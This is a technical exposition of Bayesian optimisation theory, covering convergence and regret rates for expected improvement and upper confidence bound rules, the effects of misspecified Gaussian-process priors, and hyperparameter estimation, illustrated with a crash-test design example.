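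Bull proved that EI achieves the best rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when ν is at most 1. For smoother kernels he could prove only a rate of n^(−1/d). In two dimensions with ν = 5/2, reducing the error tenfold would take 100 times as many evaluations at that rate, compared with about 6 times as many at the best rate. EI may well be faster, since Bull proved only that it is no slower than n^(−1/d).

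EI may miss the fast rates because it may cluster its runs. With a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and a length-scale of 0.2, the posterior standard deviation at some thickness is 0.13 if the only run nearby is 0.02 away, and halving the distance halves it. If there is a run 0.02 away on each side, the standard deviation is 0.02, and halving both distances cuts it to just over a quarter. The fast rates need runs spread evenly around the promising designs, and Bull could not show that EI spreads them this way.

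Bull's remedy is to ignore EI with a small fixed probability, say 0.1, and pick a design uniformly at random from the whole range. This would use six or seven of the engineer's 65 runs. He proved that the random runs restore the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every finite ν. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the posterior and evaluates the design where that function is best. The worst-case error of Thompson sampling is within a factor of √(log n) of the best rate.

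A bound with a fast rate can still have a large constant. The constant in Bull's bound for EI contains the ratio τ(R/σ_f)/τ(−R/σ_f), where R is the objective's norm, σ_f is the prior's signal standard deviation and τ(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z). This ratio is 13 when R equals σ_f, 237 when R is twice as large and about 7,850 when it is three times as large. All these results also require a prior fixed in advance, because Bull proved that EI may never converge if its user keeps re-estimating the signal variance in the standard way.

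### Noise and information gain

Now suppose the engineer crashes real cars, and two tests of the same rail give different scores. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its variance s² is 0.25. She can no longer rule out a bump with a single test.

The theory of this case measures how much a set of tests can reveal about the objective. For tests at T points with prior covariance matrix K, the information gain is

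½ ln det(I + K/s²),

the expected reduction in uncertainty about the objective, in natural-log units. The maximum information gain, γ_T, is the largest value this can take for any choice of T points.

With a squared exponential kernel, two tests at x = 0 and x = 0.5 give an information gain of 1.61 for a length-scale of 0.2 and 1.26 for a length-scale of 1. Testing the same rail twice gives 1.10. The second test partly repeats the first when the length-scale is longer, so the engineer has less left to learn.

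Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, used γ_T to bound the cumulative regret of the upper confidence bound rule. Their argument has three steps:

1. With a large enough multiplier β, the true score is very likely to lie within β posterior standard deviations of the forecast, at every thickness and on every test.
2. The rule picks the thickness with the highest optimistic score, and that score is at least the best possible value. The regret of the test is therefore at most 2βσ(x), where σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation at the chosen thickness just before the test.
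3. The test yields information of ½ ln(1 + σ(x)²/s²). A test with a large regret must therefore be informative, and the total information cannot exceed γ_T.

Adding up over T tests gives, with high probability,

R_T ≤ β_T √(C T γ_T), with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²),

where R_T is the cumulative regret. If γ_T grows more slowly than T, apart from logarithmic factors, the average regret per test goes to zero.

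The bound is loose for small budgets. With 101 thicknesses, 100 tests and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's multiplier is 5.9 and C is 5.0. The maximum information gain is at least 3.0, because 100 tests of a single rail provide that much. The bound on cumulative regret is therefore at least 227, or 2.3 per test. Testing rails at random has an expected regret of at most 1.3 per test if the objective comes from a GP with a length-scale of 0.2. In simulations, Srinivas and colleagues got better results with a multiplier about 2.2 times smaller than the theorem's. On temperature readings from 46 sensors, with a kernel estimated from earlier readings, their rule and EI performed about equally well.

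### How fast the information gain grows

Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, settled the growth of γ_T, up to constant factors, for the two most common kernels:

Matérn: γ_T ∝ T^(d/(2ν + d))

Squared exponential: γ_T ∝ (log T)^(d + 1)/(log log T)^d.

For the Matérn kernels, counting bumps explains the exponent in the growth of γ_T. Suppose the engineer divides T tests equally among w^(−d) bumps of width w. Each bump gets about Tw^d tests, and averaging them reduces the noise to about 1/√(Tw^d). She cannot reliably detect a bump lower than that. Setting the bump height w^ν equal to this noise level gives a width of T^(−1/(2ν + d)). There are then about T^(d/(2ν + d)) bumps, and γ_T grows at the same rate.

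The height of these bumps, T^(−ν/(2ν + d)), is the best possible worst-case average regret, up to logarithmic factors. Making this regret ten times smaller takes 10^(2 + d/ν) times as many tests, which is 100 times the factor without noise. In two dimensions with ν = 5/2, that means about 630 times as many tests instead of 6. The extra factor of 100 arises because reducing noise tenfold by averaging takes 100 times as many tests.

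Earlier bounds were much weaker. For ten variables and ν = 5/2, Srinivas and colleagues showed that γ_T grows no faster than about T^0.96, whereas the true exponent is 0.67. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) closed most of this gap, but its proof assumes that the kernel's basis functions are uniformly bounded. Janz and his co-authors knew of no proof that either kernel meets this condition, and their own argument doesn't need it.

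γ_T determines the regret only if √(Tγ_T) is the right formula for it. In *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, Ma and Scarlett (2026) proved that it is, up to logarithmic factors, for every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed, bounded domain. Their proof uses the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the objective can vary by more than the noise can hide, instead of a count of bumps. The table gives the best possible worst-case regret over an RKHS ball, up to constant factors.

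| Kernel | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν below 2 | √(Tγ_T) | √(Tγ_T) |
| Matérn, ν of 2 or more | √(Tγ_T) | √(Tγ_T log T) |
| Squared exponential | √(Tγ_T/log T) | √(Tγ_T) |

The remaining gap for ν = 5/2 is small, since √(log T) is only 2.6 at a thousand tests. No general proof can remove the logarithm from the lower bound. On the factory's fixed grid of 101 thicknesses, γ_T grows like log T, but the best regret grows only like √T.

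The upper limits in the table come from specially designed algorithms. For the ordinary upper confidence bound rule, Srinivas and colleagues' limit on regret over an RKHS ball is about γ_T√T, because the multiplier β must grow with γ_T. With six variables and ν = 5/2, this is about T^1.05, which guarantees nothing, since regret can never grow faster than T.

### Worst case and average case

The rates over an RKHS ball are all worst-case guarantees, and the worst case can be an objective that is zero everywhere except for one tiny bump. Such an objective has probability zero under any of the usual GP priors, so an engineer who believes her prior might care more about how the search performs on functions drawn from it.

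On such functions, the upper confidence bound rule can do better than the worst-case rates. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proved that the rule's cumulative regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, for the squared exponential kernel and for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. A draw from these priors almost always has a single highest peak, rounded at the top and clearly above the others. Once the rule has found this peak, it tests mostly nearby, where each test adds little information. The information gathered then grows much more slowly than γ_T, which is calculated for tests spread over the whole range. Iwazaki simulated this with a one-dimensional objective drawn from a Matérn prior with ν = 5/2. After about 30 tests, the information gain grew as if every test had been at the same point.

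His condition for Matérn kernels is ν² ≥ 2ν + d, where d is the number of input variables. With ν = 5/2 this allows only one variable, and six variables would need ν of about 3.65 or more. The result holds with high probability but does not bound the expected regret, and its constants depend on how much higher the highest peak is than the next.

For EI, Wang and colleagues derived the first rates for noisy evaluations of an objective drawn from the prior. The error shrinks like T^(−ν/(2ν + d)) for Matérn kernels and T^(−1/2) for the squared exponential, up to logarithmic factors. They measure the error from the best noisy score so far, which can make it look smaller than it is. If the engineer tested one rail 100 times, her best score would exceed the rail's true score by about 1.25 on average, so a small error by this measure does not guarantee that she has found a good rail.

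Without noise, the upper confidence bound rule is nearly optimal in the worst case for Matérn kernels, while plain EI has that guarantee only up to ν = 1. Yet *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* reports that EI tends to find better points in experiments, so these rates are not enough to choose between the rules.

### Speed on fewer functions

A larger ν gives a faster guarantee because it covers fewer objectives. With one variable, the tent has a finite norm for ν = 1/2 but an infinite one for ν = 3/2, because that norm also depends on the second derivative and the tent's slope changes suddenly at its peak. If the engineer assumes ν = 3/2 instead of 1/2, she needs only 5 times as many runs for a tenfold smaller error, rather than 100 times as many. But she loses the guarantee if the score has a kink, for example at the thickness where the rail starts to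 buckle. She may lose less if the score is close to a smooth function, and *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) bounds the extra regret in that case.

Weaker assumptions cover more objectives but slow the search. As ν approaches zero, so does the exponent ν/d, and a narrow bump can be almost as tall as a wide one. A very good score could then lie between any two runs, however close together, which is nearly the situation in the no-free-lunch theorem.

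## What happens when a fixed prior is wrong

The rates in the previous section hold for an engineer whose prior fits her objective. If she keeps a prior that is too smooth throughout the search, she can leave the best designs untested. If the prior is too rough, she uses runs on designs whose scores she could have predicted.

### Too smooth or too rough

Suppose exact runs at x = 0 and x = 0.2 both returned 0, and the engineer uses a zero mean and a squared exponential kernel. Her forecast at x = 0.1 is 0 for any length-scale, but its standard deviation is 0.03 with a length-scale of 0.5 and 0.98 with a length-scale of 0.05.

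Suppose the rail folds unusually well near x = 0.1, where the score reaches 1 in a peak too narrow to show up at 0 or 0.2. A score of 1 is 35 standard deviations above the forecast under the longer length-scale, but only about one under the shorter. If her best score elsewhere is 0.5, EI at x = 0.1 is 0.19 with the short length-scale and less than 10⁻⁷² with the long one, so with the long one she will test practically everything else first.

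The next table compares such mistakes for objectives drawn from a GP whose length-scale differs from the one in the engineer's model. The last three columns give the root-mean-square error of her forecast at x = 0.1, again given exact scores at 0 and 0.2.

| Length-scale in her model | Standard deviation in her model | Error if the true length-scale is 0.05 | Error if it is 0.2 | Error if it is 0.5 |
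|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

If the true length-scale is 0.2 and the prior fixes it at 0.5, the prediction error is 0.19, hardly worse than the best possible 0.17. But the model's standard deviation is 0.03, more than six times too small. This might not matter much for pure prediction, but it matters in a search because the acquisition function uses the standard deviation to choose which gaps between evaluated points to sample.

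If the true length-scale is 0.5 and she assumes 0.05, her error bars are wide enough but her forecasts are poor. The model gives each neighbouring score a weight of only 0.14 instead of the correct 0.51, so the forecast falls back towards the prior mean. She also needs more runs. Six evenly spaced runs bring the standard deviation between them down to 0.03 or less with the right length-scale, but the short one requires 51. At twenty hours each, that takes about six weeks instead of five days. The difference in runs is far larger when several inputs have length-scales that are too short.

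Finding the narrow peak by luck does not correct a prior that is too smooth. Suppose she runs x = 0.1 anyway and gets 1. With the length-scale still fixed at 0.5, her forecast at x = 0.3 becomes −2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A kernel this smooth can fit a sharp rise and fall only with a function that keeps swinging, and the surprising score does not increase the standard deviation. With a length-scale of 0.05, the forecast at x = 0.3 is −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.99.

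The smoothness parameter matters too. The next table keeps the length-scale at 0.5 and changes the kernel.

| Kernel, length-scale 0.5 | Standard deviation at x = 0.1 | Height of a score of 1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.13 | 7 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Squared exponential | 0.03 | 35 |

If the objective is a draw from the Matérn prior with ν = 1/2, the squared exponential forecast is off by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.44 for the correct kernel. Its error bar is again wrong, this time by a factor of about 16. At a length-scale of 0.05, all four kernels give a standard deviation of 0.98, so the choice of ν matters most when the runs are close together relative to the length-scale.

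### A search that never leaves the first peak

With a squared exponential kernel, a search can fail even with unlimited runs. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (Yarotsky, 2012) gives a case where expected improvement keeps choosing points closer and closer to one it has already tried. The example is for minimisation, but it also applies to maximisation if the sign of the objective is flipped.

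Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²), a squared exponential with a length-scale of about 0.71. The objective is exp(−x²), which peaks at x = 0 with a value of 1. If the search starts at x = 0, the posterior mean after that one evaluation is the correlation with that point, exp(−x²), which equals the objective everywhere. Later evaluations therefore match the posterior mean exactly and change only the error bars.

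| Run | Side of 0 | Distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | left | 0.63 |
| 3 | right | 0.77 |
| 4 | right | 0.23 |
| 5 | left | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.0036 |
| 7 | left | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | right | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 9 | left | 4.1 × 10⁻²² |
| 10 | right | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

EI at the chosen point falls from 0.16 on the second run to about 10⁻⁸⁷ on the tenth. The second and third runs look like sensible exploration, but by the fifth the standard deviation is tiny everywhere. At a point such as 0.5, the forecast falls short of the best score by 0.22, so the model's probability of an improvement there falls almost to zero as the standard deviation shrinks. EI is highest very close to 0, because the shortfall there is about x², which shrinks faster than the standard deviation as x approaches 0. From the eighth run on, each run's distance from 0 is roughly half the square of the previous run's.

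Yarotsky needed arithmetic with 300 decimal digits to compute these ten points, because the usual 16 are too few after a few steps. He also proved that the pattern continues. For any squared exponential kernel, and for other kernels whose spectral density falls similarly fast, a search that starts at the top of the kernel's bump converges to that point.

EI found the maximum of this objective on its first run, but its ten runs would miss a second peak of height 2 at x = 0.5, confined to the interval between 0.3 and 0.7. None of the ten points lies in that interval, so EI would choose the same points and get the same results. The runs at 0.23 and 0.77 alone reduce the standard deviation at 0.5 to 0.10, around a forecast of 0.78, so a value of 2 is at least 12 standard deviations away. Yarotsky concluded that for every squared exponential kernel there is an infinitely differentiable objective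 whose best value EI never approaches.

### The no-empty-ball property

Vazquez and Bect had already identified this problem. They proved that EI converges under a kernel with the no-empty-ball property, a property that holds if the posterior standard deviation at a point can shrink to zero only when evaluations come arbitrarily close to that point.

1. The search range is bounded, so an endless sequence of evaluations must crowd together somewhere. Close to old evaluations there is little left to gain, so the highest EI on the range falls towards zero, at least from time to time.
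2. Suppose the search left some region empty for ever. By the no-empty-ball property, the standard deviation inside that region would stay above some fixed positive number.
3. For an objective in the RKHS, the forecast there also stays within fixed limits. EI inside the region would then stay above a fixed positive number too, which contradicts step 1.

The search therefore visits every region, however small. Step 2 fails in Yarotsky's example because the standard deviation at 0.5 goes to zero even though all the new points gather at 0.

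Under a Matérn kernel, the posterior standard deviation at a point in a gap between evaluations stays above a fixed positive value, however many evaluations are made outside the gap. This follows from the inequality |f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ σₙ(x), which holds for every f in the kernel's RKHS. The RKHS contains a smooth bump f that has height 1 at that point and is zero outside the gap. Every evaluation of f returns 0, so the posterior mean is 0 in the gap and misses the top of the bump by 1. The standard deviation there is therefore at least 1/‖f‖.

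The squared exponential kernel has no such bumps in its RKHS. The values of a function in that space on any short interval determine it everywhere, so a function that is zero outside a gap is also zero inside it. Yarotsky proved the stronger result that exact scores at any infinite set of points determine the score at every other point, even if the set lies within a tiny interval.

Vazquez and Bect's sufficient condition is that the spectral density falls no faster than some power of the frequency. Every Matérn kernel with finite ν meets this condition. The kernels exp(−α|x − x′|ˢ) meet it when s is below 2, but not when s = 2, which is the squared exponential. Under the same condition, EI also visits every region for almost every objective drawn from the prior.

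Yarotsky cautioned that his result covers only one input and the plainest form of EI, with a fixed kernel, and that many searches use too few evaluations for the long-run behaviour to show. He also noted that a trivial change to the algorithm restores convergence, for example by alternating EI with points from a fixed list that eventually covers the range, much as Bull's occasional random runs do. He still recommended a rough kernel, such as one from the Matérn family, for general objectives, partly because closely clustered points make the calculation numerically unstable.

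The engineer's factory works in steps of 0.01, so it could not carry out the sixth run in the table. On a fixed grid, EI is positive at every untested thickness and zero at the tested ones, so in exact arithmetic the search eventually tests all 101, but it may test the best one last. A Matérn kernel does not remove this risk either. With ν = 5/2 and a length-scale of 0.5, EI at the narrow peak between x = 0 and x = 0.2 is about 10⁻¹⁴ when her best score is 0.5. The theorem guarantees that she will eventually search there, but that is little help if she has 65 runs.

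### When the prior is nearly right

Most objectives are less awkward than these. A crash score might be a smooth curve plus some small effects that the kernel does not allow for. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) measures this misspecification by ε, the largest gap at any design between the objective and the closest function with RKHS norm at most B. If the score is a curve with norm at most B plus a ripple of height 0.05, then ε is at most 0.05.

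The value of ε depends on B. Under the Brownian motion kernel, a ripple of height 0.05 has norm 1.1 with five cycles and 11 with fifty. The engineer can raise B and treat the ripple as part of the function, or keep B small and treat it as error. Bogunovic and Krause point out that for many kernels, a large enough B brings ε arbitrarily close to zero if the objective is continuous. But if the score jumps from −1 to 1 at the thickness where the rail stops folding, every continuous function is off by at least 1 somewhere near the jump, so ε is at least 1 whatever B is.

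Their first algorithm is the upper confidence bound rule with a larger multiplier on the posterior standard deviation. The forecast is a weighted sum of t results, each of which the misspecification can shift by up to ε. These shifts may not cancel as random noise does, but together they move the forecast by at most ε√t/s posterior standard deviations, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the model. The algorithm adds this amount to the usual multiplier β. With ε = 0.05 and s = 0.5, it adds 0.1 on the first test and 1.0 on the hundredth.

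The resulting limit on cumulative regret after T tests, leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, is

B√(Tγ_T) + γ_T√T + εT√γ_T,

where γ_T is the maximum information gain. The first two terms are what this kind of rule pays even when the prior fits. The third is the price of misspecification. It grows at least in proportion to T, so the average regret per test no longer has to shrink to zero. For the noisy crash tests, with s = 0.5 and a hundred tests, the constants in the proof make the third term at least 8.5ε per test. A ripple of 0.05 therefore adds at least 0.42 per test to the limit.

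In the worst case, any algorithm's regret over T tests is at least proportional to εT. Suppose the objective is 0 everywhere except at a single point, where it is ε. This function lies within ε of the zero function, which has norm 0. An algorithm that gets only zeros tests at most T points, and the point with value ε can be any of the others. The algorithm's regret is then ε on every test, or εT in total. With ε = 0.05 and 100 tests, the total is 5.

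The engineer can accept an unavoidable loss of 0.05 per test, but the factor √γ_T in the upper bound is more worrying. Ignoring constants, this factor for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 after a thousand tests is 1.8 with one variable, 6.6 with six and 10 with ten. If γ_T grows almost as fast as T, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 1/√T, or 0.03 for a thousand tests.

In May 2026 Maran and Szepesvári removed the factor for a large class of kernels. Their limit is

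√(Tγ_T) + εT,

up to logarithmic factors. They used an algorithm that fits a separate GP in each region of the search space and splits a region once it holds enough tests. With one variable, ν = 5/2 and a range of length 2, a region of length 1/2 splits after 32 tests and one of length 1/4 after 1,024. When the model covers the whole range, small errors at many distant points can add up in the forecast at one point. Separate models keep each error within its own region, and the cap on tests per region keeps the sum small.

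The improvement requires, roughly, that objectives become simpler at a known rate as the region considered shrinks, and that the kernel's basis functions stay bounded. Matérn kernels meet both conditions. Without such conditions the older limit still applies, because the general problem includes linear models with about γ_T coefficients, and earlier work showed that the factor is sometimes unavoidable for those models.

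Maran and Szepesvári also studied the case where an engineer draws all her designs at random in advance and then picks the one with the highest forecast. Her penalty is ε times the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which fitting the model can magnify a small error. In general, they could bound this factor only by the square root of the effective dimension. For a one-variable Matérn kernel on a circle, they proved that it grows only logarithmically as the model's assumed noise decreases.

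### Not knowing the size of the error

Both of these upper confidence bound rules need ε, the distance between the model and the truth, as an input. An engineer who knew that distance could usually build a better model. Without ε, the standard analysis fails because the regret depends on the model's uncertainty at the best design, and the rule may never run tests near that design, which is the same problem that a prior that is too smooth causes.

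Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not need to know ε. It works in rounds, each twice as long as the last. Within a round, it always tests the remaining design with the largest posterior standard deviation. At the end of the round, it discards every design whose upper confidence bound is below the best lower bound, then starts the next round from the original prior with the surviving designs. Since the bounds ignore the misspecification, the algorithm may discard the best design. But a design whose value is within about ε√γ_T of the best always survives, and the number of rounds grows only like log T, so the regret bound is the same as before, up to logarithmic factors.

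When the available designs change from test to test, discarding designs does not work. The engineer can instead run several copies of the first algorithm, each with a different guess at ε, and divide the tests among them so that their regret bounds stay equal. She drops a copy if its total score falls too far below the others' for its bound to hold, which shows that its guess was too small but does not tell her the value of ε.

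### The wrong prior mean

Theoretical work has focused mostly on the kernel. Rodemann and Augustin (2024), in *Imprecise Bayesian optimization*, used simulations to compare the effects of different parts of the prior. For each of 50 standard test functions with one to seven inputs, they varied one of four parts of the prior at a time and ran the search 40 times per version, with 10 random starting points and 20 further evaluations in each run. At each step they measured the gap between the best and worst versions' average results, and added up the gaps. They divided each sum by that function's average sum across the four parts, so that hard functions would not dominate.

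| Part of the prior | Total effect over 50 functions |
|---|---|
| Parameters of the mean function | 77.91 |
| Form of the kernel | 68.20 |
| Form of the mean function | 42.49 |
| Parameters of the kernel | 11.40 |

The four totals always add up to 200, so a part of average importance would score 50. On a simple bowl-shaped function of seven variables, the parameters of the mean mattered more than four times as much as the form of the kernel. On a one-variable function with many local peaks, the form of the kernel mattered most.

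The low figure for kernel parameters is surprising, because changing the length-scale can move the next run a long way. Rodemann and Augustin warn that the comparison depends on how much they chose to vary each part, though they consider the comparison between mean and kernel parameters fair. For three of the ten functions they list in detail, the effect of the kernel parameters was exactly 0. A real change of length-scale should have altered at least one search in 40, so their variations may not have changed the model much. The result is therefore better evidence that the mean matters than that the length-scale does not.

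A wrong mean matters wherever the data do not correct it. If the prior mean is m(x) and the right one is 0, the forecast after n runs is off by

m(x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ Kₙ⁻¹ m,

which is the mean at x minus the part that the observed points account for. Suppose m is a constant and the engineer has one exact run, whose correlation with the score at x is ρ. The leftover error is then m(1 − ρ). If she sets the mean at −2 and the run is half a unit away, her forecast is 1.9 too low with a length-scale of 0.2 and 0.24 too low with a length-scale of 1. A mistake in the mean therefore does more harm when the length-scale is short.

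Rodemann and Augustin proved that the regret limit for the confidence bound rule grows in proportion to the sum of these leftover errors over the search. The usual promise, that average regret shrinks to zero, is then lost. It returns if the leftover error never exceeds the posterior standard deviation at the same point. After one exact run with a prior variance of 1, this condition is

|m| ≤ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

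At a distance of 0.5, the right-hand side is about 1 for a length-scale of 0.2 and 4 for a length-scale of 1. A mean that is wrong by 2 prior standard deviations therefore breaks the condition at the shorter length-scale but meets it at the longer one. Far from all data, ρ is 0, so the mean can be wrong by at most one prior standard deviation. The theorem gives only an upper limit and, for simplicity, assumes the mean is too high everywhere or too low everywhere, so it does not prove that a wrong mean always ruins a search.

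A wrong mean sometimes helps. A mean that is too low keeps the search near the best point found so far, which is quick when the objective has a single smooth peak. Rodemann and Augustin found that changing the mean slowed some searches and sped up others. They conclude that the prior that predicts best does not always find the optimum fastest.

### Searching with a set of priors

Prior-mean-RObust Bayesian Optimization (PROBO) uses a set of priors instead of a single one, an approach taken from the theory of imprecise probabilities, where such a set represents ignorance. The set contains Gaussian processes with every constant mean, positive or negative, and the variance of the constant grows with its size. Updating each process on the same data gives a highest and a lowest forecast at every point. PROBO adds a multiple of the gap between these forecasts to the ordinary upper confidence bound.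 This makes the search more likely to test designs whose forecasts depend heavily on the choice of prior mean.

In the usual case the gap is

2c |1 − kₙ(x)ᵀKₙ⁻¹**1**| / (**1**ᵀKₙ⁻¹**1**),

where **1** is a vector of ones and c sets how wide the set of priors is. After one exact run the gap is 2c(1 − ρ), which has the same shape as the leftover error from a wrong mean. It is zero at tested points, and it shrinks everywhere as results accumulate.

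Rodemann and Augustin tested PROBO on graphene production. Graphene is a form of carbon that can be made by firing a laser at a plastic film. From 210 real experiments, they built two artificial objectives, one predicting quality from the laser's irradiation time and the other from its power. They ran each method 60 times, with 10 starting points and 90 further evaluations per run. On the time objective, PROBO beat the ordinary confidence bound at all three settings they tried. It also beat EI late in the search, and it beat every other rule except one that only explored. On the power objective, EI beat PROBO. No method came close to the best quality of 5.5.

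Some of the gain may come from extra exploration of any kind. The ordinary confidence bound had a multiplier of only 1, so with a prior variance of 1 its exploration term is at most 1. With the same prior variance, ten well-separated results and c = 50, one of the values tested, PROBO's extra term is about 10 far from the data. A purely exploratory rule was also competitive on the same objective, which supports this explanation. On artificial functions, PROBO did well when there were many peaks but did worse than its rivals on smooth functions with one or two.

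PROBO also handles only one input. When the researchers combined all four graphene variables into one, it was no longer significantly better than the ordinary confidence bound. The user still has to choose c, which is hard to interpret, though a range of means is a weaker assumption than a single mean. In *Robust Generalizations of Stochastic Derivative-Free Optimization*, Rodemann (2021) had earlier tried four ways of protecting a search from a wrong mean. Two of them beat the standard method on specific types of problem.

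### Outliers and heavy tails

A GP model with normal noise also assumes that extreme results are very rare. If a sensor fails during a crash test and returns a score of 8, the model treats that score as a real measurement and raises its forecasts for similar rails. Suwandi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization with q-Exponential Surrogates*, tested a model whose forecasts allow for more extreme scores. It uses the usual GP formulas for the forecast's centre and scale, but a number q sets how heavy the tails are. A q of 2 gives the normal distribution, and smaller values make extreme scores more likely.

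They tuned the four settings of an antenna array and the three settings of an adaptive filter, with 100 evaluations and 10 repetitions each. One version used clean data, and in the other, bursts of interference corrupted both the signals and the scores. The table gives the final results for the upper confidence bound rule in decibels, where higher is better.

| Model | Antenna, clean | Antenna, corrupted | Filter, clean | Filter, corrupted |
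|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GP | 7.71 | 6.96 | 30.4 | 13.9 |
| q = 1.5 | 7.88 | 8.02 | 30.6 | 15.9 |
| q = 1 | 7.62 | 7.71 | 30.1 | 15.4 |
| q = 0.5 | 6.79 | 7.01 | 28.4 | 13.8 |

With q = 1.5, the slightly heavier tails did not hurt performance on clean data and improved it by 1 to 2 decibels on corrupted data. With q = 0.5, the model lost about 1 decibel on the clean antenna and 2 on the clean filter because the search explored too much. The rule multiplies the standard deviation by a factor that grows quickly as q falls. At the same confidence level, the multiplier is 3.1 for an ordinary GP, 4.5 for q = 1.5, 9.6 for q = 1 and 92 for q = 0.5. At 92 standard deviations, the forecast has almost no influence on where the search goes next.

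In these experiments the researchers re-estimated the kernel's hyperparameters after every evaluation, so the results isolate the assumption about tails and not the effect of a fixed length-scale. With only ten repetitions, the averages on corrupted antenna data are uncertain by up to half a decibel. But when the researchers compared the methods repetition by repetition, the advantage of q = 1.5 over the best rival method was statistically significant on both problems.

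A search can disappoint even when the prior is right. Many programs estimate EI by averaging over a limited number of randomly sampled kernel parameters. Schröder, Klar and colleagues (2026) show in *ORTHOBO* that the sampling error can reverse the order of two candidates with similar EI, so the program runs the worse one even though its model is sound. They reduce this error with a statistical correction that leaves the average EI unchanged. The correction cannot fix a model of the wrong kind, so they also combine several different models.

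## Estimating the prior during the search

Users usually re-estimate the kernel's hyperparameters after every evaluation rather than keep one prior for the whole search. This can correct a bad first guess, but the new estimate is based on evaluations at points that the earlier guesses helped to choose.

### Marginal likelihood

The standard way to judge hyperparameters is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gave to the observed results before seeing them. *ALAS* (2026), a paper on learnable kernels, gives the usual formula. For a zero-mean GP with hyperparameters θ and noise variance s², the logarithm is

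log p(y | θ) = −½ yᵀ(Kₙ + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(Kₙ + s²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term measures fit and falls when the results do not match the correlations the kernel assumes. The second term penalises complexity. A flexible prior spreads its probability over many possible sets of results, which makes the determinant large and leaves less density for any one set.

Suppose the engineer has exact scores at x = 0 and x = 0.2, and uses a squared exponential kernel with variance 1.

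| Length-scale | Complexity term | Fit term, scores 1 and 1 | Fit term, scores 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | −0.62 | −0.79 |
| 1 | 1.62 | −0.50 | −12.75 |

If both scores are 1, a length-scale of 1 is 4.5 times as likely as one of 0.2. If the second score is 0, a length-scale of 0.2 is about 39,000 times as likely as one of 1, because a length-scale of 1 almost rules out a drop of 1 over so short a distance.

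Maximum likelihood picks the hyperparameters with the highest marginal likelihood. After two runs with equal scores, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale grows, so the engineer's software returns the longest length-scale it allows. This prior is so smooth that the search would miss a narrow peak between the two runs, like the earlier one near x = 0.1.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation guards against this by adding the logarithm of a prior on the hyperparameters. One common software default for the length-scale is a gamma distribution that peaks at 0.33 and has a mean of 0.5. With this prior, the two equal scores give an estimate of 0.49 instead of an unlimited one. A single score gives no information about the length-scale in this model, so MAP returns the prior's peak. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) reports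 this result in a test with 1,000 variables and one observation. Maximum likelihood left the length-scale at its starting value in the same test, because the likelihood was too flat for the fitting program to move. For problems of that size, some researchers use a prior that favours longer length-scales as the number of variables grows.

A third option is to average over the hyperparameters instead of choosing one value. Suppose the engineer considers the three length-scales in the table equally likely at first. After two scores of 1, their probabilities are 0.09, 0.17 and 0.74. She computes EI under each length-scale and averages the results using these probabilities as weights. At x = 0.1 the average is 0.038, compared with 0.006 for a length-scale of 1 alone. In practice the length-scale can take any value, so programs average over a sample drawn from its posterior.

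### Why the search's own data mislead the estimate

All three methods learn from a small sample that the model helped to choose. If the current estimate is too smooth, the search has no reason to test the regions that would show this, so the new results come from places where the smooth model already fits the data.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, give the example of a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. The upper confidence bound rule tests mainly the straight part, so most of the posterior probability falls on length-scales much longer than the true one, even with a prior that favours short length-scales. Averaging over the posterior does not help, because nearly all the length-scales in the average are too long.

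Berkenkamp and his co-authors attribute the problem to the model, not the estimation method. Because the kernel is stationary, the model applies a length-scale learned in one small region to the whole range. The function with one bump belongs to the kernel's RKHS but would be a very unlikely draw from the prior. They say maximum likelihood is often good enough when the objective does resemble a draw.

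*Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) uses the same function. With a length-scale fitted to five points, the search keeps returning to x = 1, although the maximum is at x = 0.3. A suitable length-scale leaves enough uncertainty around 0.3 for the search to find the maximum.

### Bull's non-convergence theorem

Bull proved that estimating the signal variance by maximum likelihood can prevent EI from ever converging to the optimum, even on an infinitely smooth function in the RKHS. Locatelli had found the same failure in 1997 for the Brownian motion prior. Bull's theorem covers every kernel of finite smoothness, including the Matérn kernels under which EI with a fixed prior always converges.

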